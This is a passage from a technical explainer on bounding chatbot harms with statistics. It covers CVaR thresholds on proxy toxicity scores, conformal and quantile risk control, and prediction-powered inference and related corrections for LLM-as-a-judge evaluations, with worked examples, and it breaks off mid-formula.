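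The same problem can arise when an operator chooses a system prompt, the standing instructions given to a chatbot. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) warns that the prompt with the most helpful replies on a test set may also produce unacceptably toxic replies for some users. *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about training on human feedback, which typically maximises the average reward and so does too little to prevent rare, severe outputs. An operator worried about such outputs can set a limit on the worst cases instead of the average.

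### Value-at-risk and CVaR

Suppose people rate ten replies, and the ratings in order are 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The mean is 0.24.

The value-at-risk (VaR) at level β is the smallest loss that at least a share β of outputs do not exceed. With β = 0.8, it is the eighth-lowest of the ten ratings, 0.3. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst 1 − β share of outputs. The worst two replies have losses of 0.6 and 0.9, so the 80% CVaR is (0.6 + 0.9)/2 = 0.75.

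VaR doesn't depend on how bad the worst outputs are. If people had rated each of the worst two replies 1, the 80% VaR would still be 0.3, while the CVaR would rise to 1. The mean would rise only to 0.29.

An operator can limit VaR with the same search that the previous section used for averages. The 90% VaR is at most 0.3 exactly when no more than 10% of outputs have a rating above 0.3, so the operator can count those outputs as bad and use the exact binomial bound. In an example from Zollo and colleagues, an organisation wants 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of its chatbot's replies have a toxicity below 0.05. For a single system prompt, 39 rated replies would be enough if all of them were below 0.05. Because the organisation is comparing 25 combinations of instructions and sample answers, a Bonferroni correction raises the number to 80 replies for each combination. It can then deploy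 the most helpful combination that passes.

CVaR is useful only when people rate severity on a scale. If each reply is rated either good or bad and a share p is bad, the CVaR is p/(1 − β), as long as p is no more than 1 − β. Limiting the 90% CVaR to 0.5 is the same as limiting the share of bad replies to 5%.

With graded ratings, a limit on the average loss limits CVaR only weakly. If losses cannot be negative, the CVaR is at most the average loss divided by 1 − β, so an average loss of 0.05 allows a 90% CVaR of up to 0.5. Chatbot B reaches that maximum, while Chatbot A's 90% CVaR is 0.05.

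A more general formula also covers tied ratings and cases where the worst 1 − β is not a whole number of replies:

CVaR = min over t of [ t + mean of max(r − t, 0) / (1 − β) ].

For the ten ratings, the minimum occurs at t = 0.3. The last two ratings exceed 0.3 by 0.3 and 0.6. These excesses average 0.09 over all ten replies, so the minimum value is 0.3 + 0.09/0.2 = 0.75. For any fixed t, the expression in brackets is an ordinary average, so bounds for averages can also be used for CVaR.

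### Taking the worst of several candidates

Chen and colleagues limit the CVaR of human ratings by setting a threshold on the proxy score. Their method has six steps:

1. Generate several candidate replies to each calibration prompt and have people rate all of them.
2. For a given threshold λ, keep the candidates with a proxy score below λ.
3. Record the worst human rating among the candidates kept. If there are none, record 0, because the chatbot would decline to answer.
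4. Average the worst 1 − β of these losses across the n prompts to estimate the CVaR.
5. Add a margin for sampling error to get an upper confidence bound.
6. Choose the largest λ for which the bound is at most α, both at λ and at every stricter threshold tried.

For example, suppose one prompt has four candidates with proxy scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, and people rate their toxicity as 0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7.

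| Threshold λ | Candidates kept | Loss recorded for this prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | None | 0 |
| 0.08 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.40 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.70 | 4 | 0.7 |

Raising λ can only add candidates, so it never lowers the loss for a prompt or the CVaR across prompts. If one threshold is too lenient, all higher ones are too. The search can therefore choose a threshold that is too lenient only if the bound is too low where the true CVaR crosses the target, so the operator does not need to correct for the number of thresholds tried.

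Because the recorded loss is the worst rating among the candidates that pass, the guarantee covers whichever of them the chatbot sends.

### Calculating the margin

To find the margin for CVaR, Chen and colleagues replace every loss below the β-quantile with the quantile itself. If s is the standard deviation of these floored losses, the bound is

estimated CVaR + z × s / ((1 − β)√n),

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence.

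Suppose an operator has 1,000 calibration prompts and wants to keep the 90% CVaR at or below 0.25. At one threshold, the estimate is 0.22 and s is 0.06. The standard error is 0.06/(0.1 × 31.6) ≈ 0.019, so the margin is 0.031 and the bound is about 0.251, just above the target. With 4,000 prompts and the same estimates, the margin would be half as large and the threshold would pass.

An operator who implements the method could get the variance wrong by following the paper's pseudocode. The pseudocode uses a general variance formula for a whole family of risk measures, and the printed version appears to omit the gaps between successive losses. Without those gaps, the result doesn't depend on the ratings, and it would be correct only if the losses were spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the worked example, the printed formula would reduce the margin from 0.031 to 0.009 and the bound to 0.229,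 so the threshold would pass, but the true confidence would be about 68% instead of 95%. The formula with floored losses, which the same paper derives for CVaR, avoids this error.

### What a poor proxy costs

The guarantee holds even when the proxy is poor, because the operator uses human ratings to measure the risk at each threshold. But a poor proxy lets in bad candidates early as λ rises, so the operator has to stop at a very low λ.

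Chen and colleagues measure the resulting cost as the average number of replies that the chatbot has to generate before one passes:

cost = average over prompts of 1 / P(a reply to that prompt passes).

Difficult prompts account for most of this average. If 90% of replies pass on half of the prompts and 10% pass on the other half, the chatbot generates about 5.6 replies per prompt, even though the average pass rate across prompts is 50%. If even one prompt has no reply that can pass, the average number of replies is infinite.

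To see how many replies the chatbot may have to generate for each one it sends, suppose that 2% of replies have a toxicity of 1 and the rest 0, whatever the prompt. People rate 32 candidates per prompt, and the target for the 90% CVaR is 0.25. At most 2.5% of prompts can then have a toxic reply among the candidates that pass. If the proxy scores are random, the threshold can let only about 4% of replies pass, so the chatbot generates about 25 replies for each one it sends. A perfect proxy would let 98% of replies pass.

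The filter isn't needed in this example, because sending the first reply to every prompt would give a CVaR of 0.02/0.1 = 0.2, which already meets the target. The 25 attempts are needed only for a guarantee that would hold even if the chatbot always picked the worst candidate that passed. An operator who fixes the selection rule in advance needs ratings only for the replies that the rule would select, and also avoids most of the extra attempts. The loss for a prompt may then fall as λ rises, but fixed-sequence testing allows for that.

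### The toxicity experiment

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of text openings for studying toxic output. They generated 40 replies to each prompt with Llama 2 7B, removed poor or repetitive ones, and kept at most 32. They used 60% of the prompts for calibration and 40% for testing, and set targets between 0.15 and 0.35 for the 50%, 75% and 90% CVaR.

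Detoxify scored these replies in place of human raters. The three proxies were retrained copies of Detoxify whose scores had rank correlations of 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78 with the original's.

The average CVaR on the held-out prompts stayed within the target, even with the weakest proxy. The chatbot needed fewer attempts per prompt as the correlation rose. Human raters could be harder to match, because they disagree with each other and may notice things, such as sarcasm, that both the original classifier and its copies miss.

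The experiment is also too small to check the 95% confidence level. The researchers repeated it on 15 random splits of the prompts and reported averages across them. Even if all 15 splits had met the target, the true success rate could be as low as 82%.

### Ties, rare failures and refusals

Chen and colleagues prove an asymptotic guarantee, meaning the true confidence approaches 95% as the number of calibration prompts grows. Their proof also assumes that losses vary continuously, so no two prompts have exactly the same loss. This is false in practice because every refusal has a loss of exactly 0. Ratings are often tied too. For example, the average of ten people's yes-or-no answers can take only eleven values.

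Ties at zero are mostly harmless for CVaR, which depends only on the upper tail. A gap in the ratings can be a bigger problem. Suppose exactly 90% of prompts have a loss of 0 and the rest have a loss of at least 0.5. Every t from 0 to 0.5 then gives the same 90% CVaR, so the normal approximation behind the margin fails and the estimate tends to be slightly too low.

Rare, severe failures are a bigger concern, because a small calibration set may contain none of them. Suppose 1% of prompts lead to a loss of 1 and the rest to a loss of 0, so the true 90% CVaR is 0.1. About 13% of calibration sets with 200 prompts will contain no failures. For those sets, the estimate and the standard deviation are zero, so the 95% upper bound is zero too. The bound is too low at least 13% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

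An operator can guard against this by using the exact binomial upper bound on the failure rate, which is 1.5% when 200 prompts produce no failures. At that rate, the 90% CVaR could be as high as 0.15.

The theorem also doesn't match the way Chen and colleagues suggest deploying the chatbot. It counts a prompt with no passing candidate as a refusal, with a loss of 0. But they describe generating replies until one passes as the most cost-effective approach, and a chatbot that does this never refuses.

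As with the average error, unlimited retries can make a large difference. Suppose 5% of prompts are hard. Each reply to a hard prompt has a 0.5% chance of passing, and the ones that pass have a toxicity of 0.8. Replies to all other prompts are harmless. With 32 candidates per prompt, about 85% of hard prompts have no passing candidate, so the 90% CVaR in calibration is about 0.06. In use, the chatbot keeps trying until a reply passes, so every hard prompt gets a toxic reply and the CVaR is 0.40.

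The remedy is to generate no more replies in deployment than in calibration, apply the same quality filters, and decline to answer if no reply passes. The experiment had only 40 stored replies per prompt, so it could not test what happens with unlimited attempts.

Counting refusals as zero also changes what the CVaR measures. If the chatbot declines 40 of 100 prompts, the worst 10 all come from the 60 it answers, so the 90% CVaR over all prompts is only the 83% CVaR over answered prompts.

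### More cautious bounds

Other methods provide guarantees for calibration sets of any size, without assuming continuous losses. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) does this by first bounding the whole distribution of losses, which limits how high each quantile could plausibly be. Averaging the highest plausible values over the worst 1 − β of losses gives an upper bound on the CVaR.

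The simplest version uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. It gives a distance

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

such that, with confidence 1 − δ, the observed share of losses below any value is within ε of the true share. For 1,000 prompts and 95% confidence, ε is 4.3 percentage points. Up to 4.3% of future losses could therefore be worse than anything in the calibration set, and the bound has to assume that they are all 1. Those cases alone make up 43% of the worst tenth, so the bound on the 90% CVaR can't be lower than 0.43, even if every calibration loss is zero. In the earlier example, where the estimate was 0.22, it would be at least 0.55.

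DKW allows the same error everywhere, although the sample is more informative about the extremes. With 1,000 losses, we can be 95% confident that no more than 0.3% of future losses will exceed the largest one seen. The Berk–Jones bound therefore allows less error near the ends of the distribution. It has to hold for all 1,000 ordered losses at once, so it allows somewhat more than 0.3% at the top, but still much less than DKW. Snell and colleagues tightened the Berk–Jones bound by dropping the lower losses, which don't affect the CVaR.

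On a task in which a model lists the objects in a photograph, the DKW bound on the CVaR was 1.0, the largest possible loss, so it provided no information. The Berk–Jones bound was 0.45, and the tightened version was 0.42. The thresholds chosen with either version of Berk–Jones had an actual CVaR of about 0.21, about half of either bound.

The bounds are cautious because they cover the whole distribution, but this also makes them hold for every β at once. An operator who sets a threshold using the 90% CVaR can later report bounds on the average or the 95% CVaR without further correction. Chen and colleagues' margin is valid only for a measure chosen in advance. In their toxicity experiment, all three methods kept the average CVaR within the target, but DKW required the most generated replies and Chen and colleagues' method the fewest. The advantage of their method grew as β increased.

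There is also a middle course, which uses the formula for CVaR with a fixed t. The operator picks t before looking at the calibration ratings, perhaps from a pilot study, and applies the empirical Bernstein bound to the average of max(r − t, 0). Suppose the 90% quantile in the earlier example is 0.12 and the operator has chosen t = 0.12. The average excess is 0.010, and its upper bound is 0.0227. The bound on the CVaR is then

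0.12 + 0.0227/0.1 ≈ 0.35.

That is well above the 0.251 from the normal approximation, but it holds for any number of prompts and allows ties. It is much lower than the DKW bound. A poor choice of t loosens the bound but does not invalidate it.

*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) describes how to control CVaR directly instead of through a high-probability bound. As with the panel rule of Cheng and colleagues, the guarantee has no separate confidence level and so protects less against an unlucky sample. The method also requires losses that move in only one direction as the threshold increases. *Conformal Risk Training* also trains models with this calibration built in, which worked better in its experiments than calibrating after training.

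### Occupancy-based control

Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, aim for a bound that works with small calibration sets but is less conservative than Berk–Jones. The n calibration losses divide the range of possible losses into n + 1 bins, and each of m new losses falls into one of them. If all the losses come from the same source, every possible combination of counts across the bins is equally likely.

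With one calibration loss and two new ones, for instance, the calibration loss is equally likely to be the lowest, the middle or the highest of the three. There are therefore three possible outcomes, each with a 1/3 chance: both new losses are higher than the calibration loss, both are lower, or one is higher and the other lower.

To compute the bound, the operator simulates many random divisions of the new losses among the bins. In each simulation, the operator sets every new loss to the highest value in its bin and calculates the CVaR. The upper bound is the (1 − δ) quantile of the simulated CVaRs.

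Shi and colleagues tested this on finding tumours in medical images, listing objects in photographs and recognising emotions in text. The loss was the share of true labels, or tumour pixels, that the model missed. They aimed to keep the 80% CVaR of this loss at or below 0.40 with 90% confidence. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times, with 200 calibration cases and 500 test cases in each run.

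| Method | Runs within target: tumours | Runs within target: photographs | Runs within target: emotions | Average distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berk–Jones, tightened | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.32 to 0.34 |
| Chen and colleagues | 84.4% | 84.1% | 84.4% | Not reported |
| Occupancy-based | 93.5% | 95.9% | 92.5% | 0.08 to 0.14 |

The occupancy-based method was much less wasteful than Berk–Jones. On the photographs, the model had to list an average of 3.3 objects to meet the target, compared with 6.8 under Berk–Jones.

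Shi and colleagues conclude that the method of Chen and colleagues is not valid for small calibration sets, because it met the target in only 84% of runs rather than 90%. Most of that shortfall probably comes from how Shi and colleagues scored the runs. They compared the target with the CVaR of the 500 test cases, which varies by chance, whereas the method bounds the CVaR of the whole population. At 90% confidence, the margin is 1.28 standard errors of the calibration estimate. With 200 calibration cases and 500 test cases, the difference between the calibration and test estimates has a standard deviation of √(1 + 200/500), or 1.18, of those standard errors. Since 1.28/1.18 ≈ 1.08, even an exact bound for the population would have passed in only about 86% of runs.

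The variance formula could also have contributed. When Shi and colleagues describe the rival method, they print the version that omits the gaps between losses. Their code may still have used the correct formula, and the results suggest that it did. A margin that ignored the losses would probably have succeeded at different rates on three such different tasks, but the actual rates were almost identical.

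The proof for the occupancy-based method has a gap. Before the calibration losses are drawn, the possible divisions of new losses among the bins are equally likely, but this is no longer true once the calibration losses are known. If the only calibration loss is unusually high, for example, two new losses will probably both fall below it. The proof still treats the divisions as equally likely when it uses the actual calibration losses to rank them. In one example, two calibration losses and two new ones are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the risk is the average loss, and the confidence level is 50%. An inequality that the proof relies on should then hold at least 50% of the time, but it holds only about 40% of the time.

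The final bound still holds in that small case because the method counts each new loss as the highest value in its bin, which makes it somewhat conservative. The method is well tested, with encouraging results, and the bound may well hold in general, but this has not yet been proven.

The method also limits the CVaR of a fixed number of new outputs, such as the next 500. For a chatbot that will answer an unlimited number of prompts, Shi and colleagues describe a version in which this number tends to infinity. Their printed formula for this version uses the lowest value in each bin, apparently by mistake, since an upper bound requires the highest.

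*Spectral Conformal Risk Control* (Esfeh, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a very similar simulation for the long-run risk of computer-vision models. The method can also control a blend of risks, such as one that gives 95% of the weight to the average loss and 5% to the 90% CVaR, which suits an operator who cares about both. The paper's main theorem attributes the remaining chance of error to the simulation alone. But an unlucky calibration set can make an unsafe threshold look safe however many simulations the operator runs, so the stated confidence deserves the same caution.

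### Turning the threshold into a score

Chen and colleagues also suggest using the calibrated thresholds to give proxy scores a clearer meaning. The operator runs the search for a range of target levels and records the threshold λ̂(α) for each. A looser target allows a higher threshold. The rescaled score of an output with proxy score r is then

min{ α : λ̂(α) ≥ r }.

Suppose the thresholds for the 90% CVaR are as follows.

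| Target α | Threshold λ̂(α) |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 |

A reply with a proxy score of 0.22 fails at targets of 0.15 and 0.20 and passes at 0.25, so its rescaled score is 0.25. The formula gives the smallest risk level at which the operator would accept the reply, though the paper describes this number as the smallest level at which the operator would reject it.

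The rescaled score is the tail risk that the operator would have to tolerate to accept replies with proxy scores that high, not an estimate of that particular reply's toxicity. Scores from different classifiers become easier to compare, because 0.25 means the same human-rated risk for both if the operator calibrated them on the same prompts with the same β and confidence level. Like temperature scaling, rescaling never reverses the order of two replies, so it cannot correct a weak proxy's ranking errors.

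The score also depends on the size of the calibration set. With more rated prompts the margins usually shrink, so a reply's score can fall even if the reply and the proxy stay the same. The guarantee applies only to a target that the operator fixed in advance. An operator who picks a target after seeing the rescaled scores, to let a favourite reply through, no longer has the stated confidence. Chen and colleagues leave the theory of the rescaled score to future research.

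## Using the proxy to get more from few human ratings

Suppose an operator has human ratings for 500 of a chatbot's replies and proxy scores for another 50,000. If 10% of the replies are bad, estimating that rate from the human ratings alone gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, and halving the error would take another 1,500 ratings. The proxy scores can replace some of those additional ratings if the operator corrects for the proxy's mistakes.

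It is tempting to treat the proxy's verdicts as if people had given them. Suppose people would call 10% of the replies bad but the proxy flags only 6%. Pooling the two sets gives

(500 × 10% + 50,000 × 6%) / 50,500 ≈ 6.04%.

With so many cases, the standard error appears to be only 0.1 points, so the 95% upper bound is about 6.2%. An operator with a limit of 8% would wrongly conclude that the chatbot passes comfortably.

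### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the human ratings to measure the proxy's average error and then removes it. With r for the human rating and r_m for the proxy score, the estimate is

mean of r_m over the N unrated outputs + mean of (r − r_m) over the n rated outputs.

In the example above, the second part would be about 4 percentage points, so the estimate would be 6% + 4% = 10%. If both groups of outputs come from the same source, the estimate is right on average however bad the proxy is, because the proxy's expected score is the same in both groups and cancels out, leaving the average human rating.

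A good proxy makes the estimate more precise. Dorner and colleagues give its variance as

Var(r_m)/N + Var(r − r_m)/n.

The first term almost vanishes when N is large, and the second is small when the proxy and people mostly agree.

Suppose 10% of replies are bad and the proxy also flags 10%, but the two disagree on 6% of replies: 3% are bad and unflagged, and 3% are harmless and flagged. The human ratings alone give a variance of 0.09/500 = 0.00018. With PPI it is

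0.09/50,000 + 0.06/500 ≈ 0.000122.

An operator with only human ratings would need about 740 to reach that precision, so the proxy adds the equivalent of 240 ratings.

Suppose 42 of the 500 rated replies, or 8.4%, are bad. The proxy flags 8.0% of these replies but 10% of the other 50,000, which suggests that the rated sample happens to contain unusually few bad ones. PPI's corrected estimate is 10% + (8.4% − 8.0%) = 10.4%.

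This correction goes slightly too far, because it treats each missing flag as one missing bad reply. In this example, 70% of flagged replies are bad and so are 3.3% of unflagged ones, so a missing flag stands for only about 0.67 of a bad reply. A tuned version, known as PPI++, scales the correction by a weight w:

mean of r over rated outputs + w × (mean of r_m over unrated outputs − mean of r_m over rated outputs).

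Setting w = 1 gives plain PPI, and w = 0 ignores the proxy. The best weight is

w = Cov(r, r_m) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(r_m)),

which is 0.66 here. The estimate for this sample becomes 8.4% + 0.66 × 2.0% ≈ 9.7%. The variance falls to 0.000101, which is as precise as about 890 human ratings.

Tuning matters most when the proxy is weak. If the proxy disagreed with people on 12% of replies instead of 6%, plain PPI would be only as precise as about 370 human ratings, fewer than the operator has. The tuned version would be as precise as about 560. With the best weight, the tuned version is never less precise than the human ratings alone, but the operator has to estimate that weight from data, which adds some error when there are few ratings.

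When harms are rare, a proxy can be a useful filter and still save few ratings. The proxy in the earlier table of 1,000 replies caught 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, with a harm rate of 2%. Even with unlimited unrated replies, tuned PPI would make 1,000 ratings only as informative as about 1,290 ratings without the proxy, and plain PPI would make them as informative as about 400. Most of this proxy's flags are false alarms, so the number of flags is a poor guide to the number of harmful replies.

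PPI also works with graded scores, but plain PPI assumes that one point on the proxy's scale matches one point on the human scale. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen and colleagues show that the most precise approach is to estimate the average human rating at each proxy score and use that estimate instead of the score. They simulated a judge with a three-point scale whose top grade covered outputs of much higher quality than the other two. Plain and tuned PPI both gave valid intervals, but estimating the human rating with a flexible curve, or with a separate average for each grade, gave narrower ones.

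### Setting a threshold with the combined estimate

The same idea can make the search for a threshold less cautious. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Einbinder, Ringel and Romano, 2024) still searches from the strictest threshold to the most lenient and stops at the first failure, but it computes the upper confidence bound at each threshold from both the rated and the unrated cases.

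To supplement a few human ratings, the operator needs a machine verdict on each unrated reply, which should usually come from a different model than the score being thresholded. If the same classifier supplies both, calling replies bad above 0.5 and accepting them below 0.3, every accepted reply gets the same verdict, so the verdict adds no information. A slow but accurate judge is a better source, and it is practical because it only has to run once over a stored set of replies.

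When each reply is either good or bad, the bound is simple to derive. The judge either flags a bad reply or misses it, so

share of bad replies ≤ share that the judge flags + share that are bad and missed.

The operator estimates the first share from the unrated replies and the second from the rated ones and computes an exact binomial bound for each. The two chances of error must add up to δ. Einbinder and colleagues recommend giving most of δ to the second bound, which depends on far fewer cases.

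In the earlier search, the threshold of 0.40 failed because 12 of its 350 accepted replies were bad, which gave an upper bound of 5.5% on the rate of bad replies. Suppose a slower judge flags 3% of 35,000 unrated replies that pass the same threshold, and misses only 1 of the 12 bad replies in the rated sample. With δ = 0.05 split into 0.005 and 0.045, the upper bounds are about 3.2% for the rate of flagged replies and 1.4% for the rate of bad replies the judge misses. Their sum, 4.6%, meets the 5% target, so the threshold would pass as long as the stricter ones also passed and the operator had chosen this method before looking at the ratings.

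The bound holds even if the judge is inaccurate, provided that the rated and unrated replies come from the same source and nobody used the rated ones to train or select the judge. Bad replies that the judge misses turn up among the rated cases and raise the second term. If the judge flags many harmless replies, the first term rises, because the bound counts every flagged reply as bad. A judge that flagged 6% of accepted replies would therefore make the threshold fail, even if most of those flags were wrong.

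For fractional ratings, Einbinder and colleagues assign each rated case an equal block of unrated ones, which would be 100 each with 500 rated and 50,000 unrated. For each block they compute

W = average machine-rated loss in the block + human-rated loss − machine-rated loss of the rated case.

The PPI estimate is the average of the W values, which are independent, so the betting method can bound their mean. But W can range from −1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, so the bound is loose when there are few ratings. The weight also has to stay at 1 unless the operator has separate data for choosing it. Without such data, the larger gain from tuning the weight is available only with a normal approximation, which can fail in small samples.

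Two experiments tested these bounds. The first used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. An image classifier listed possible labels for each photo, and the aim was to include the right one at least 85% of the time, with 90% confidence. The machine verdicts came from the classifier's top guess, which was right for about 81% of photos.

Over 100 random splits, the naive method of pooling machine and human labels missed the target. With 130 human labels, the normal approximation missed it in 18% of runs, more than the permitted 10%. The version for yes-or-no losses did best with few labels, but the betting version overtook it as labels increased. The set-up favoured the yes-or-no version because the machine's loss could never exceed the true loss, so ignoring false alarms did not loosen the bound. An operator whose judge raises many false alarms can expect a smaller benefit.

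In the second experiment, a small language model read film reviews and could stop early once it was confident about whether a review was positive. The researchers limited how often stopping early turned a right answer into a wrong one. With 300 labelled reviews and 50,000 unlabelled ones, the model usually stopped earlier under the yes-or-no version than with human labels alone, but never stopped early under the betting version. With 4,000 labelled reviews, the betting version beat human labels alone and the yes-or-no version lost its advantage.

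Neither experiment used human ratings of a model's outputs. The labels recorded what was in a photo or whether a reviewer liked a film, and the models predicted both well. Automatic judges of toxicity or helpfulness may agree with people much less often. The method would then still be valid but would save fewer human ratings.

### Correcting verdicts with sensitivity and specificity

An older correction starts from the judge's sensitivity q₁, its specificity q₀ and the share p of outputs that it flags. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen used these to correct estimates of how common a disease is:

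θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

If q₁ = 0.9, q₀ = 0.7 and the judge flags 60% of outputs (p = 0.6), the corrected estimate is that 0.3/0.6 = 50% of all outputs are bad.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply this formula to judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They estimate q₁ from n₁ outputs that people rated bad and q₀ from n₀ that people rated harmless. The variance is then approximately

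[ p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/n₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/n₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

Their confidence interval also adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each rated group and adjusts the unrated outputs similarly, which makes it more reliable in small samples. In simulations with the same q₁ and q₀, 1,000 judged outputs and 200 rated ones, the 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals that ignored the judge's errors almost never did.

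The corrected estimate can still be worse than having no judge. With 250 rated outputs of each kind and 50,000 unrated ones, the example has a standard error of 2.9 points. A random sample of 500 human ratings alone would have one of 2.2 points. Lee and colleagues derive when the judge helps. If its sensitivity and specificity both equal q and there are plenty of unrated outputs, the condition for large samples is

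θ(1 − θ) ≥ q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)².

When half of all outputs are bad, q must be above about 85%. When 5% are bad, it must be about 96%.

Lee and colleagues also propose choosing how many bad and harmless outputs to rate. The operator first rates about ten of each to get rough values of q₁ and q₀, and then aims for

n₀ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)) × n₁.

In their simulations, this gave shorter intervals than rating equal numbers of each. However, an operator doesn't know which outputs are bad until people have rated them. Picking outputs the judge flags would distort the estimates of q₁ and q₀, so the operator would need a collection of outputs that people have already labeled and on which the judge makes the same kinds of error.

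The rule also assumes a very accurate judge. For the proxy with a 2% harm rate, the rule would divide 500 ratings into about 46 harmful and 454 harmless outputs. The best division under the variance formula is about 14 and 486, close to the 10 and 490 that a random sample would contain on average. In this case, the rule is far better than an equal split but slightly worse than random sampling.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the same correction into a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a limit α. They convert the limit on human-rated failures into a limit on the judge's flags:

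α′ = (1 − q₀) + (q₀ + q₁ − 1)α.

With q₁ = 0.9, q₀ = 0.95 and α = 5%, the judge would flag 9.25% of replies from a chatbot at the limit. A chatbot passes if its flagged share is below 9.25% by a margin that allows for error in all three estimated rates.

Feng and colleagues also derive when this test is more likely than one based on the human labels alone to pass a safe model. Suppose the true failure rate is 2%, the limit is 5%, and the judge catches 90% of bad replies. By their formula, the judge helps only if it wrongly flags fewer than about 0.5% of harmless replies. The judge in the example wrongly flags 5% of them, about ten times as many.

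The paper states that its test controls false passes at any sample size, but the theorem lets the false-pass rate exceed its limit by an amount that shrinks only as the numbers of rated bad and harmless outputs grow. A set of 500 replies with a 2% failure rate contains only about ten bad ones, so the exact binomial bound on the human ratings would be safer for such a set. In most of the experiments, tests based on PPI were also more likely than the paper's own test to pass a safe model.

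### Which correction to use

For a single chatbot with its own random sample of human ratings, tuned PPI is usually the best choice. These are the results for the worked example with 10% bad replies, 500 ratings and 50,000 unrated replies:

| Method | Standard error | Equivalent number of human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | 1.34 points | 500 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.51 points | 390 |
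| Plain PPI | 1.10 points | 740 |
| Tuned PPI | 1.00 points | 890 |

Chen and colleagues prove that this order of the three corrections holds for yes-or-no verdicts in large samples. Rogan–Gladen does badly because it divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which magnifies any error when the judge is weak. In their simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen's intervals were about ten times as wide as those of tuned PPI.

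They also estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, using real votes from Chatbot Arena. They used the votes on 10% of the comparisons as human ratings and had GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judge the rest. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with tuned PPI, 0.35 to 0.44 with plain PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen.

But 10% of these datasets is only 41 to 49 votes, and a standard interval from that many votes alone would be about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. The judges therefore seem to have added little or nothing, even with the best method. Their sensitivity and specificity summed to between 1.14 and 1.46, where 1 is no better than guessing.

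Rogan–Gladen is attractive in practice because an operator can measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for several chatbots. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this reuse can go badly wrong. The study compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and took the true labels from the answer key. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

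| Subject and judge | True difference | Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | Tuned PPI, separate labels for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

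In biology, the shared correction favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Both judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Mistral Large's Youden's J (q₀ + q₁ − 1) was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Tuned PPI favoured the better model but overstated the difference, possibly because the labelled questions were unrepresentative.

The maths result is more worrying in practice because the warning signs were weak. J was between 0.40 and 0.67, and the difference in J between the two models could have been due to chance. The shared correction still showed a clear advantage for Qwen when there was almost no difference between the models.

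Sharing labels between models is still risky with PPI. Fiedler proves that applying PPI to one model with labels from another avoids bias only if the weight w is 1/J, which turns PPI into Rogan–Gladen. With J = 0.09, the weight would be about 11, so even a small difference in how the judge treats the two models would become a large error. When each model has its own labels, the best weight shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse, and the estimate relies more on the human ratings. An operator who wants to share error rates should first measure them separately for each model, which removes much of the saving.

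Shen and colleagues instead accept a small bias in return for lower variance. They estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together by maximum likelihood, restricting the error rates to a 75% interval calculated from the human-labelled cases. This stops the estimate from relying on implausible error rates when there are few labels.

The researchers tested this on toxic comments from Jigsaw and unsafe replies from the chatbot Alpaca-7B. The mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with tuned PPI and similar methods, equivalent to having about 10% more labels. Grouping the cases by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately reduced the error by up to 23% on Jigsaw and by more than 30% on the unsafe replies when labels were scarce.

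The researchers' theory does not guarantee these gains, because it covers fixed error rates, not ranges taken from the same labels. A mistake in the assumed rates also causes a bias that more data does not remove. For rare failures, the false-flag rate matters most. At a failure rate of 2%, an error in that rate biases the estimate 49 times as much as an equal error in the judge's sensitivity. The method suits an operator who wants the best single estimate, but one who needs an upper confidence bound for a threshold would do better with the bounds of Einbinder and colleagues or human ratings alone.

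### How many ratings a judge can save

There is a limit to what any correction can achieve. Dorner and colleagues prove that with yes-or-no ratings and verdicts, no unbiased method can multiply the value of the human ratings by more than

1 / (1 − ρ²),

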